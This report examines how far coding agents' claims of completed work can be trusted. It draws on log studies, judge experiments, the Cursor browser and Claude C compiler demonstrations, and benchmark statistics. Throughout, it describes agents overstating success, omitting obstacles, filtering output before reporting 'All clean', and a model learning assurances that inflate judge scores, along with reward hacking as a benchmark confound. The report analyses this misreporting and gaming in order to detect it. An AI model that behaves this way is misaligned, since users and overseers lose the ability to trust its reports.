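| The work meets the request | "Cancelling works and sends the email. I ran four tests." | The same message, but the agent ran no tests |
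| The work falls short | "Cancelling works, but the email doesn't send yet." | "Cancelling works and sends the email." |

An agent that admits the email doesn't send tells the company what is left to do. If the agent reports that the email sends, the company may discover the problem only when people turn up for a cancelled meeting. The false statement about tests does less harm because the feature works, but it might lead a developer to skip a check.

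A report can also be accurate when the agent is wrong about its code. More than half of the failed submissions in the twenty-request chains followed a passing test run. An agent that reported only that those tests passed would have been right, but the passing tests were not enough evidence to claim that the code worked.

### Complaints in 20,574 sessions

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied logs of 20,574 developers' sessions with coding agents, some in a code editor and some in a terminal. They looked for "misalignment", which they define as a breakdown that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or objects to what it did.

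GPT-5.4 read each session and extracted 29,896 possible episodes. It sometimes flagged behaviour the developer never complained about, so a second pass checked each episode against the conversation and discarded nearly half. Two experts read 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% of that sample genuine.

Agents reported their own work inaccurately in 22.58% of the episodes, or about 3,600. Typically, the agent announced that a deployment or a test had succeeded, and the next message showed that it hadn't. The only more common problems were breaking a rule the developer had stated and misreading the request. The 22.58% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often agents misreport their work across all sessions.

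The share of episodes made up of inaccurate reports grew between February 2025 and April 2026, and in the pooled data the trend is too strong to be chance. But terminal sessions were concentrated in the later months, and inaccurate reports make up a larger share of episodes in terminals (26.66%) than in editors (20.36%). When Tang and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was large enough to rule out chance.

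The number of complaints about inaccurate reports can also fall while their share of all complaints rises. If total complaints drop from 100 to 60 and the share rises from 20% to 25%, the number drops from 20 to 15. Misalignment per user message fell over this period, though some of that may again reflect the shift to terminals, where developers object less often per message.

### A database fix that created no tables

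Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, looked more closely at what agents get wrong when they report on their work. (They are not the ProgramBench team.) They call a claim unfaithful if the records of the agent's work contradict it or if it goes beyond what those records support.

In one case, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables when the server started. It then assured the user that the change "ensures tables exist" before two other parts of the program tried to read them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors.

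The agent looked at the routine again only after the user complained. The routine split the file of SQL commands into chunks and discarded any chunk that began with a comment. Every chunk did, so the routine discarded all the SQL and created nothing. The agent had in fact edited the code and added the calls, but it had never checked whether any tables existed, which one database query would have shown.

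Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 of the episodes that Tang's team had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept those in which the user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. An admission is weak evidence on its own, because a model may agree with a user who is mistaken, so the researchers also compared each claim with the commands, outputs and file changes in the log. They classified 339 claims this way and left another 56 unresolved.

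| What the agent got wrong | Claims (of 339) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated the success of the task | 235 (69.3%) | It raises a default search limit from 100 to 20,000 and promises the user all the results, but the page still asks for 100 |
| Misreported what it had observed or done | 45 (13.3%) | It reports that pending to-do items went from 6 to 14, when the folder holds 10 |
| Gave a faulty technical explanation | 42 (12.4%) | It blames silent audio on one component without ruling out the others |
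| Credited evidence or work to the wrong thing | 28 (8.3%) | It calls a new release healthy, but the health check covered the previous one |

The counts add up to more than 339 because some claims belong in two categories.

The database claim is one of 56 in which the agent treated a real intermediate step as proof of the final result. In another, the agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for its host program. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung the next time the user tried it.

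Agents often do real work before wrongly reporting that a task is complete, which makes the error harder to spot. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to GitHub and reported "Done." But it had pushed to the project's main repository instead of the contributor's own copy, where the pull request came from, so the pull request the user wanted to update was unchanged.

### What a challenged claim costs

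After a false or unsupported claim was discovered, dealing with it took an average of 4.3 more user turns, with a median of three. The agents' recorded time averaged 12.71 minutes but was under six minutes in half the cases. These times exclude the pauses before each user message, so they are a poor measure of how long people spent checking the agent's work.

An accurate report would not have saved all of this effort either. After the misdirected push, somebody would have had to find the right repository and send the changes there anyway. An accurate report would mainly have saved the user from discovering the problem by accident.

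Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions. The rate was still 31% when Yang and colleagues excluded the first complaint in each case. Software that doesn't work annoys people however the agent describes it, so the logs can't show how much of the dissatisfaction came from the agent's report.

### Claims that nobody challenged

Both studies described so far depend on a user noticing something wrong. To see what users might have missed, Yang and colleagues randomly sampled other sessions and checked the claims in one report from each against the earlier records. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim.

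Many such claims seem to go unchallenged. All of these sessions come from SWE-chat, a collection that supplied 5,785 of the sessions in Tang's study. Even if each of the 1,221 episodes had come from a different session, they would cover only 21% of those 5,785. Yet the researchers found an unfaithful claim in 37% of their sample by checking just one report per session. The sample also left out sessions they had used to develop their method. Some of the unchallenged claims may have been too minor to mention.

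The 37% also isn't a rate of false statements, because a true claim can still count as unfaithful if the records don't support it. For example, an agent might change one form, promise that every form now works, and happen to be right. The researchers did not apply the label just because a test was missing. They also left some claims undecided, so a reviewer with access to the running software might have found more problems or cleared some of the reports.

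The developers had all chosen to log and publish their sessions, so the results describe early adopters working on public code. Someone who gave up on an agent halfway may never have saved a log. Claude models wrote about 95% of the annotated responses in SWE-chat, so the results also mostly describe one company's models. Yang and colleagues caution against treating 37% as the rate for the whole collection, let alone for coding agents in general.

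### Why a confident ending can mislead a judge

If users miss false claims, a company might have a second model read each session and decide whether the agent succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested this on simulated customer service, where a database shows whether the agent changed a booking or issued a refund.

Agents failed 1,730 of 9,876 tasks. In 616 of these failures (36%), the agent claimed success in its last message, for example by announcing a refund that wasn't in the database. In another 44%, the agent admitted that it couldn't finish or handed the task to a person, and the rest were unclear. False claims of success made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2, the lowest share, and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the highest.

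These are shares of failed tasks, and most tasks succeeded. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of all such claims would have been false. The 7% is the relevant figure for a user who sees only the claims, but the 36% better measures how candid an agent is when it fails.

Five model judges then read a sample of the sessions. Advani measured them by AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge gives a higher failure score to a randomly chosen false success than to a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, 0.64, when it could not see the agent's closing message. It scored 0.58 with the message, and giving it the full task specification did not help either (0.63).

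The judges did notice failure when the agent admitted it. When they were shown two agents that had both failed, one claiming success and the other admitting failure, they were more confident that the second had failed in roughly 70% to 80% of pairs. A developer who used such judges to score agents would be rewarding the agents for hiding their failures.

Advani also trained a simple classifier on the words in the sessions, and it reached an AUROC of about 0.83. When it flagged a tenth of the sessions, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. This comparison greatly overstates the classifier's advantage. The published precision and recall imply that about 7% of the sessions the classifier scored were false successes, compared with about 45% of those the judge scored. When 45% of sessions are false successes, flagging a tenth of the sessions can catch at most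 22% of them, so the judge's 13% is better than it looks. The AUROC figures are the fairer comparison because they don't depend on the share of false successes.

The classifier learns which wording tends to go with false claims, and it doesn't check the database either. It did much worse when Advani trained it on airline conversations and used it on shop conversations, or the reverse.

In a second experiment, older coding agents worked with simulated apps and recorded either success or failure when they finished. Of the failed runs with such a record, the agents marked 75.8% as successes. The judges' best AUROC there was 0.54, but this isn't evidence that the judges were bad. The sample contained only failures, some admitted and some not, so a perfect judge of whether the task was complete would answer "no" every time and score 0.5. The customer-service result is evidence that the judges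 were bad, though all five are old models and newer ones may be harder to fool.

### Comparing each claim with the records

Yang and colleagues built a tool, FaithDetector, that judges an agent's report one claim at a time, since a single verdict on a whole session can rest on an overall impression. The tool gives GPT-6 Astra the report and the records from before it, but withholds anything the user wrote afterwards. The model picks out the claims that the records could confirm or contradict, then looks for the relevant commands, outputs and code, using the four categories of error as a guide. For a claim of success, it must check which requirements and conditions the evidence covers. For a test result, it must check whether the test ran on the version that the agent delivered. It returns a verdict on each claim, with the evidence and reasons.

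FaithDetector caught a false claim in one report. The agent said that a list had "infinite scroll", meaning that more items load as the user scrolls down, but the code had a "Load more" button instead.

For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the same reports and records and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. This baseline missed the scrolling claim. The researchers' published rates imply the following counts for the 2,356 claims in the test.

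| Method | Unfaithful claims flagged (of 484) | Faithful claims flagged by mistake (of 1,872) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 | 42 | 93.06% |
| Baseline | 289 | 78 | 80.42% |

F1 combines precision P (the share of flags that are right) and recall R (the share of targets found) as 2PR / (P + R). Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. It doesn't fully reflect the practical difference between the baseline, which missed 195 unfaithful claims, and FaithDetector, which missed 63.

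Some of the advantage may come from the way the researchers phrased the task. A model asked one open question may mention only the worst problems, while FaithDetector has to go through the claims one by one. The comparison doesn't show how much the categories themselves help. Yang and colleagues also warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector, which would make the detector look more accurate than it is.

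Unfaithful claims also cluster. Only 57 of the 435 reports contained three or more unfaithful claims, but those 57 must contain at least 336 of the 484 found, an average of about six per report. A user who finds one unfaithful claim therefore has good reason to check the rest of the report.

### Obstacles left out of the report

A report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose a company asks an agent to import last year's bookings from a spreadsheet, but the spreadsheet isn't there. The agent writes the import code, tries it on three bookings it made up, and reports, "I added the import and it loads bookings correctly." Someone checking each claim might find nothing wrong, because the agent left out what the company most needs to know, which is that the spreadsheet was missing.

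According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company's two newest models made more omissions of this kind than GPT-6 Astra in two tests, where they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that the system card calls these "known obstacles", so the models had apparently encountered them but didn't report them.

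OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce how often the models leave obstacles out of their reports. This suggests that the models can usually report an obstacle when told to. The improvement therefore comes partly from the harness, and a developer who runs the same model in another harness may not get it.

Penalising false claims would not reduce omissions and could increase them, since an agent can avoid every false claim by saying very little. To detect this problem, Yang and colleagues propose comparing three reports on the same work: one that overstates the result, one that is accurate, and one so cautious that it leaves out real progress. The work should get the same score each time, and only the accurate report should get full marks for reporting.

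### Why "unfaithful" does not mean "deliberate"

A claim is unfaithful if it doesn't match the records, whether the agent misunderstood its own work, forgot a result or meant to mislead. The agent in the database case probably believed its claim. Discarding the SQL may not have caused an error message, so the agent may have had no sign that anything was wrong until the user complained.

One agent ran a tool that checks code for faults, kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked", and reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error and showed that the line the agent had kept can appear even when there are faults. The agent had discarded the part of the output that could have contradicted its report. This looks suspicious, but agents often filter long output to save space, and the log doesn't show why this one did.

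Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause of about 48% of the inaccurate self-reports. Some reports in AgentSWE contradicted results the agent had seen earlier, but even then the cause is uncertain, because the harness may have dropped those results when it summarised a long conversation.

Advani found that when Qwen3-Max-Thinking falsely reported success, it tended to argue in its written reasoning that an action should have worked and then say that it had, without checking. This looks more like carelessness than a plan to deceive, though written reasoning may leave out part of what led to the answer.

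Training could also produce overstatement without any intent to deceive. Tang and colleagues suggest that current rewards may favour working code and answers that sound complete, because accurate reporting is harder to measure. Yang and colleagues point to a related case, Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model that had to predict the output of software tools learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. These assurances raised its scores from a model judge without making the predictions more accurate. Nobody has yet shown that the same process explains coding agents' reports.

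OpenAI uses a stronger label, "deception". Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists "Coding Deception" under avoiding deceptive interactions with users. A controlled test can come closer to establishing intent than a log can, because the testers know which obstacle the agent met. But an agent that doesn't mention a missing file may be hiding the problem, or it may have learned to write short summaries of what went well.

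An instruction to report obstacles can help when the agent knows about them. It would not have helped the agent that discarded the SQL, because that agent needed to look in the database for the tables.

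## Demonstrations: a browser and a C compiler built by agents

In early 2026, Cursor announced a web browser and Anthropic announced a C compiler, both written almost entirely by agents. Such announcements are claims of completion, and most readers can compare them only with a screenshot or a video. In these two cases, the companies also published the code, so outsiders could run it. The models used are now old, so the projects are a poor guide to what current agents can build, but they show how much a demonstration can prove.

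### What Cursor announced

In January, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote on X, "We built a browser with GPT-5.2 in Cursor". He said the agents had worked for a week without interruption and produced more than three million lines of code, and that the browser "kind of works". Briefly's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale* quotes his description of the rendering engine, which turns a page's code into what appears on screen. He said it was "from-scratch in Rust" and included text shaping and a "custom JS VM" for running JavaScript. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the announcement had over six million views.

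Cursor's blog post, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, was more careful. Lin wrote that Cursor gave its agents the goal of building a browser from scratch, and reported that they had written over a million lines of code in 1,000 files after close to a week. Most of the post was about coordinating hundreds of agents. It linked to the code and showed the browser on screen, but it didn't state that the browser worked, and it included no build instructions or particular version to try.

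The two line counts differ by a factor of three, and a later report gave a total of about 1.6 million lines. The counts may come from different dates or include different files, and none of them is evidence that the browser works.

### Failed builds, then a working one

Two days after the blog post, the pseudonymous developer embedding-shapes tried to build the browser and got 34 errors. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) also reports that the project's automatic checks were failing and that none of the latest 100 commits (saved sets of changes) compiled cleanly. embedding-shapes suspected that the browser had never compiled, and proposed that a browser announced this way should at least compile and display a trivial web page.

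*Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), an interview with the engineer behind the project, suggests a different explanation. Lin said that about 2,000 agents worked at once at the peak. Cursor let them commit code with small errors, because requiring every commit to compile would have slowed them all down. Lin said that agents usually fixed an error within a few commits and that the number of errors stayed stable. But with so many agents at work, the project can fail to compile for long periods even if each error is brief, because new errors appear before old ones are fixed.

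The 100 commits that embedding-shapes tried were about 0.3% of the project's nearly 30,000. If most of the commits came from the week-long run, those 100 cover roughly half an hour of work. The test shows that someone who downloaded the code that day couldn't use it, but not that the browser never compiled.

By 19 January, Cursor had published a version that compiled, along with instructions. The developer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, followed them on a Mac and got a working browser window. Google's home page looked mostly right, except that the buttons had the wrong style and a huge plus sign appeared beside one of them. Willison's own blog was legible, but a closing quotation mark appeared several times. Three days later, Lin showed Willison the browser loading GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, which were usable but slow. JavaScript was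 off because one agent had disabled it while others were still writing the engine.

embedding-shapes and Willison were probably both right about the code they tested. Their results conflict only if one treats "Cursor's browser" as a single fixed thing.

### What "from scratch" left out

The project's list of outside libraries started another dispute. On the forum Hacker News, the commenter nindalf found that the list included html5ever and cssparser, which belong to the existing browser engine Servo, and rquickjs, which connects Rust programs to the existing JavaScript engine QuickJS. The commenter concluded that the browser was just calling code that people had written.

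A list of libraries doesn't show how much of the work each one does, and Willison saw the obvious display faults as a sign that the agents hadn't simply wrapped an existing engine. But Lin confirmed part of the complaint in an interview. The browser used a library called Taffy to position elements in two common kinds of page layout, and Lin agreed that the agents should perhaps have written some parts like this themselves. One agent had added QuickJS because the agents' own JavaScript engine wasn't ready. Lin had never told the agents which libraries they could use.

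Truell's list of components therefore overstated what the agents had built. The custom JavaScript engine existed only as unfinished code, and the browser used HarfBuzz, an established library, for text shaping. This was a sensible choice, since other browsers use HarfBuzz too, but it meant that the text shaping wasn't "from-scratch".

Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* later explained that the browser was an experiment in coordinating agents, and that Cursor never meant outsiders to use it and expected the code to have flaws. Few people who saw Truell's earlier announcement would have known this.

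Cursor did not give a dollar cost either. The Register's *Cursor is better at marketing than coding* cites an estimate of 10 to 20 trillion tokens (the units of text that models process), which would cost several million dollars.

### One person, one agent and three days

embedding-shapes responded to Cursor's project by building a browser too. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, describes the result. In three days, embedding-shapes and a single Codex agent produced 20,000 lines of Rust that display web pages. The program uses no outside Rust libraries, though it relies on the operating system to draw text and images. Willison tried it on the same blog. Everything was in the right place, and the only visible fault was a missing image.

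The small browser rendered that one page about as well as Cursor's did, with roughly an eightieth of the code. So producing pages of the quality in Willison's screenshots didn't require thousands of agents or a million lines of code.

Cursor's experiment still has some value, because a skilled engineer directed the single agent for three days, whereas Lin said that nobody could steer Cursor's agents during a run, only stop them. Cursor's project may also have covered far more of what a browser has to do, but a comparison on one blog can't show whether it did. Scores on a conformance suite, a large public set of tests for how a browser should behave, would have made a much better comparison. Willison mentions that such suites exist, but none of these posts gives any scores.

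### What Anthropic announced

A compiler translates the code that people write into instructions that a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler. They worked for two weeks without internet access, in nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions, and produced 100,000 lines of Rust for just under $20,000.

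Carlini reported that the compiler could build a version of Linux 6.9 that starts up on three families of processor. It could also build the databases SQLite, PostgreSQL and Redis, the video converter FFmpeg, the machine emulator QEMU and the game Doom. It passed 99% of most compiler test suites, including the "torture tests" for GCC, a widely used open-source compiler.

The agents wrote all the code, but with a good deal of help from Carlini, who worked mostly on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to stop this. Then all 16 agents got stuck compiling Linux, because each hit the same bug and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini had GCC compile most of the files, chosen at random, and Claude's compiler compile the rest. If Linux then failed to run, the fault had to be in the files that Claude's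 compiler had handled, so different agents could track down different bugs.

Carlini also published a list of limitations:

- On x86 processors, the compiler calls GCC for the code that starts Linux, because its own version comes to over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32.
- Its assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy. The demonstration video used GCC's.
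- It can't build every project and is "not yet a drop-in replacement for a real compiler".
- The programs it produces run more slowly than GCC's do with all of GCC's optimisations switched off.
- An expert would have written better Rust.

The project's README, Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, says the compiler passes all 237 of PostgreSQL's regression tests and 7,331 FFmpeg tests, and calls it a drop-in replacement for GCC. Claude wrote all of the README except one paragraph, in which a person warns that nobody has validated the code for correctness and that the documentation may contain false claims. The test results in the README are therefore the agents' own claims of completion and need the same checking as any others.

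### "Hello world" and the Linux kernel

Within hours of the release, a user reported that the compiler couldn't build the README's example, a program that prints one line of text. The build failed on new installations of two Linux distributions, Fedora and Ubuntu, because the compiler couldn't find the standard file `stddef.h`. The report drew more than 200 comments.

figitaki (2026), in *Fix #1*, traced the cause. C compilers come with their own copy of `stddef.h`, but Claude's compiler was looking for GCC's copy, in a fixed list of folders that covered only GCC 10 to 14. The newer systems had GCC 15. The fault had nothing to do with translating C, and adding a few folder names would fix it. Still, it stopped some users from compiling anything, and it shows that a compiler advertised as having no compiler-specific dependencies was using files from a GCC installation. The proposed fix, from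 early February, was still open at the start of March.

The result on Linux was also mixed. *CCC vs GCC* (2026) reports that Claude's compiler compiled all 2,844 C files in the kernel, the core of Linux, without an error. Linking then failed with about 40,784 errors, so there was no kernel to start. This test used a different set-up from Carlini's, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Carlini's video used GCC's assembler and linker, while this test used GCC only for the start-up code and the files already written in assembly language.

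The claim that a compiler "can build Linux" needs detail about what the compiler achieved. ndesaulniers, who spent nearly a decade getting another compiler to build Linux, treats building the kernel, starting it and generating correct code as separate milestones.

### Right answers and one very slow query

The same tester compiled SQLite with both compilers and ran 42 database operations on each build. Both gave the right answers. The GCC build, with optimisation off, took 10.3 seconds, while the build from Claude's compiler took two hours and six minutes, 737 times as long.

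However, one query took 7,432 seconds, about 98% of the total. Without it, Claude's version was still roughly 10 to 15 times slower than GCC's.

*CCC vs GCC* attributes the query's slowness to inefficient code that runs about a billion times. That can't be the whole explanation, because code that is ten times slower per step is still only ten times slower after a billion steps, and this query was 158,000 times slower than GCC's version. GCC's version also finished in 0.047 seconds, much too fast for a billion steps, so it must have used a quicker method. Claude's compiler may have introduced a fault that makes SQLite use a slower method to get the same answer, which a test that only compares answers would miss.

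### Programs that should not compile

A compiler should also reject programs that break the rules of the language. *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* (2026) found that programs built with the two compilers gave matching output across a wide range of valid code, but Claude's compiler rejected only two of six programs with deliberate mistakes. It silently accepted two that GCC rejects: one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two, and one that defines the same variable twice with different values. GCC only prints a warning for the remaining two, so the gap between the compilers is smaller than "two out of six" suggests.

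Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) finds the same weakness and suggests that it comes from the training data, since published code mostly compiles and so contains few such mistakes. Carlini's choice of goals may also have contributed. Linux and SQLite don't contain these mistakes either, so a compiler can build both without ever checking for them.

Shape of Code also found code for a standard optimisation that had no effect on the programs it tried. This resembles the unused library code in the Microsoft experiment. In both cases, someone who only reads the source would conclude that the feature exists.

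### Testing with random programs

The worst fault in a compiler is a miscompilation, in which it accepts a valid program and silently produces one that behaves incorrectly. Regehr's research group makes two tools, Csmith and YARPGen, that generate random C programs to find such faults. Regehr (2026) investigated reports that Claude's compiler had miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. Those failure rates are high for a compiler that passes 99% of standard tests.

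Regehr then ran YARPGen repeatedly, reduced each failing program to a few lines and asked Codex to fix the bug. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 more YARPGen programs revealed no miscompilations, and neither did about 200,000 programs from Csmith. Regehr hadn't used Csmith to find the bugs, so it served as a hidden test, and its result suggests that the fixes weren't just fitted to YARPGen's programs. With no failures in 200,000 programs, the true failure rate on programs of this kind is probably below one in 65,000. But both tools use only part of the C language, and Regehr expects that more bugs remain in the rest of the language.

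Chris Lattner, who has spent much of his career building compilers, including Clang, calls the result a "competent textbook implementation" in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He compares it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team and considers that remarkable. But some design choices look to him like attempts to pass tests instead of solving the general problem, and he doubts that the compiler would work well beyond its test suite. The fixed list of folders supports this criticism. Regehr had also thought the compiler might be hopelessly specialised, but found that 11 fairly basic repairs were enough for it to handle his tools' programs. He still thinks that people who work on production compilers wouldn't find it useful even as a prototype.

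Whether the compiler was built "from scratch" was also disputed. Carlini calls the project clean-room because Claude had no internet access, but Claude's training data included GCC and LLVM, another major compiler. Lattner believes that Claude effectively translated large parts of them into Rust, which he regards as normal learning. Shape of Code searched for some of the comments in Claude's code and found no copies. Whether or not Claude reused existing code, the result is weaker evidence of how well agents can build programs that have no well-known predecessors.

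### Why the compiler was easier to check

Outsiders learned much more about the compiler than about the browser, and learned it faster. People had been writing tests for C compilers for decades before Claude's existed, and large projects such as PostgreSQL come with their own tests. Anyone can also write a new C program, compile it with both Claude's compiler and a reference compiler, GCC, and see whether the results match. Nobody has to work out the right answer in advance, so a tool can run hundreds of thousands of these comparisons overnight.

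A browser's output can be compared with Chrome's in a similar way, but two screenshots may differ slightly without either being wrong. Much of a browser's behavior also appears only when someone uses it.

The agents in Anthropic's project used test suites like these while they worked, so the 99% is a score on visible tests. The random programs, the programs with deliberate mistakes and the newer versions of Linux were closer to hidden tests, and they exposed most of the faults described here.

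### What one success can establish

A demonstration can prove that something happened at least once. Anthropic's project proved that agents can write a C compiler that handles SQLite, however many bugs it has. It is also hard to disprove that a working version exists. The failed builds in January showed that one version of Cursor's browser didn't compile, but Willison was using another version three days later.

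One success doesn't show how often an agent succeeds. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of completing a project. If a company tries 20 times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and the company could publish only that success. To readers, it would look the same as a demonstration by an agent that succeeds every time. There is no evidence that Cursor or Anthropic did this, but neither published a success rate.

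The cost of a working compiler also depends on how often attempts succeed. If an attempt costs $20,000 and one in five succeeds, each working compiler costs $100,000 on average. Carlini's figure covers only the fees for using the model, not the time of the expert who wrote the tests and got the agents unstuck.

A reader can ask for five things that make a demonstration easier to judge.

| What to ask for | Why it matters | Cursor's browser | Anthropic's compiler |
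|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed version | Everyone tests the same code | Missing from the blog post | Full source history |
| Build instructions | Outsiders can run it | Added within a week | Included, but the example failed on newer systems |
| Logs | Readers can see what the agents did | Public commit history | Public commit history, but not the prompts |
| Failed runs | They show how often it works | Failed ways of coordinating agents, but no success rate | Weaker results from earlier models, but no success rate |
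| Human interventions | They separate the agents' work from people's | None during a run, according to Lin | A person wrote tests and changed the set-up |

A company can easily publish a specific version of its code with build instructions, and doing so would have prevented much of the argument over Cursor's browser. Getting companies to disclose failed runs is harder, because those runs make the product look worse and nobody outside the company knows they exist.

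Carlini also reported some earlier results from giving the same project to every model in the Claude 4 series. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could. This comparison is more informative than a single success, but Carlini may also have improved the tests and the harness between models. To separate the model's contribution from the effect of those improvements, someone would have to run each model several times under the same conditions.

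## What shows that a new model is more capable

Suppose a company announces that its new coding model solves 72% of a benchmark's 500 tasks, up from 68% for the old one. The new model may be more capable, but at least seven other things could explain the four-point gain.

| Rival explanation | How it could add four points | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The new model had a lucky run, or the tasks happened to suit it | The gain is larger than reruns and a fresh draw of tasks would produce |
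| Better harness | The company also improved the tools or instructions around the model | Both models run in the same harness, and the gain appears in a second harness too |
| More compute or attempts | The new model had more time, or the company counted its best try | Both models have the same budget, and only one attempt counts |
| Contamination | The new model's training data included the solutions | The gain also appears on tasks newer than either model's training data |
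| Broken tasks | The new model is better at guessing requirements the task leaves out | The gain also appears on tasks that passed an audit |
| Reward hacking | The new model exploits the grader more often | The gain remains after reviewers fail every run that exploited the grader |
| Selective reporting | The company left out benchmarks on which the new model did worse | The company named its benchmarks in advance and published every result |

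### How much chance can add

If a model solves a share p of n independent tasks, the 95% interval for its score is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The 95% confidence interval for a pass rate is widest when the rate is 50%. With 500 tasks, the margin of error at that rate is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 500) = 0.044, or plus or minus 4.4 percentage points.

Tasks from the same project are often not independent, because an agent that misunderstands how the project works may fail many of them. SWE-Milestone has 98 graded stages from only seven repositories. The interval would be 9.9 points either way if the stages were independent, but Cuadron and Gupta put it at 29.8. About 11 independent tasks would give an interval that wide, so the 98 stages are weak evidence of how a model would do on other projects. The best system's one-stage lead on SWE-Milestone is therefore almost no evidence that it is more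 capable. The 4.4-point interval for SWE-bench Verified may also be too narrow, since nearly half of its 500 tasks come from Django.

Scores also vary when the tasks stay the same. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which the same model was run ten times on SWE-bench Verified in the same harness. The best and worst runs were 2.2 to 6 points apart, depending on the set-up, so a four-point gain between two single runs could easily be due to chance.

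A paired comparison makes better use of the data by accounting for which tasks each model solved. Suppose a new model, A, and an old model, B, attempt the same 500 tasks.

| | B solves it | B fails it |
|---|---|---|
| A solves it | 300 | 60 |
| A fails it | 40 | 100 |

A solves 360 tasks (72%) and B solves 340 (68%). The 400 tasks on which they agree can't show which model is better. If the models were equally good, each of the other 100 would be like a coin toss, and A would win 50 on average with a standard deviation of 5. It won 60, which is two standard deviations more:

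z = (60 − 40) / √(60 + 40) = 2

A difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur about 5% of the time by chance, so this is borderline evidence that A is better. Treating the two scores as separate samples would give a z of only 1.4, because that method doesn't account for both models having faced the same easy and hard tasks.

The same four-point gain would be weaker evidence if A alone had solved 160 tasks and B alone 140, because z would then be 20 / √300, or about 1.2. Readers can't distinguish these cases using only the two percentages, so evaluators should publish the result for each task. The test also assumes that the tasks are independent, so z = 2 would overstate the evidence if most of A's 60 wins came from one project.

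Small benchmarks often miss real differences. Liu and Han calculate that with 45 tasks, a paired comparison of two harnesses would detect a difference of a dozen points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of about five points four times out of five.

Selective reporting makes chance results look more convincing. If a company compares two equally good models on ten independent benchmarks, there is about a 22% chance (1 − 0.975¹⁰) that at least one will show a statistically significant lead for the new model.

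### Three Claude models under the same conditions

Cuadron and Gupta used BOBA-Bench, whose chains each contain 20 requests, to compare three successive Claude Opus models while keeping most conditions fixed. They ran each model eight times on each of the same 280 chains, in the same version of mini-SWE-agent. They calculated the intervals by resampling whole repositories to allow for clustering.

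| Model (release in 2026) | Chains completed | 95% interval | Chains completed in at least one of eight attempts | Median model calls per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | 39.2% | 33.3 to 45.3 | 60.0% | 367 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 61.6% | 56.2 to 66.8 | 82.9% | 401 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | 66.7% | 61.3 to 71.9 | 83.9% | 216 |

The first step, from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, is a gain of 22.4 points, and the intervals are so far apart that chance can't plausibly explain it. The second step is a gain of only 5.1 points, and the intervals overlap, though that doesn't prove the two models are equal. Treating the scores as separate samples gives a difference of anywhere from about −2 to +13 points. A paired comparison of the same chains would probably narrow that range.

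Liu and Han's results leave the step from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 just as uncertain. They ran each model three times in Claude Code on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Opus 5 solved 35, 35 and 36 of them, and Opus 5.5 solved 36, 36 and 37.

Cuadron and Gupta gave all three models eight attempts per chain on BOBA-Bench, so the number of attempts can't explain the gains. Unequal numbers of attempts could easily have misled readers. Opus 4.8 completes 39.2% of chains per attempt but 60.0% when the best of its eight attempts counts, and that difference is almost as large as the gain from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.

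Compute is harder to rule out. All three models ran at the "high" effort setting, but Cuadron and Gupta note that their settings don't equalise compute. Opus 5 made 9% more calls than Opus 4.8, an increase unlikely to explain such a large gain, and Opus 5.5 made about half as many as Opus 5. But calls vary in length, so these counts don't show which model used the most compute.

The hidden tests ran in a separate container, so reward hacking is an unlikely explanation. Cuadron and Gupta scanned 26,355 runs from a related experiment and confirmed no case of an agent defeating the grader. Some requests may still be unfair, but the selection method should have favoured the oldest model, Opus 4.8. It helped to write the requests, and those it could solve on its own were more likely to be included in the benchmark.

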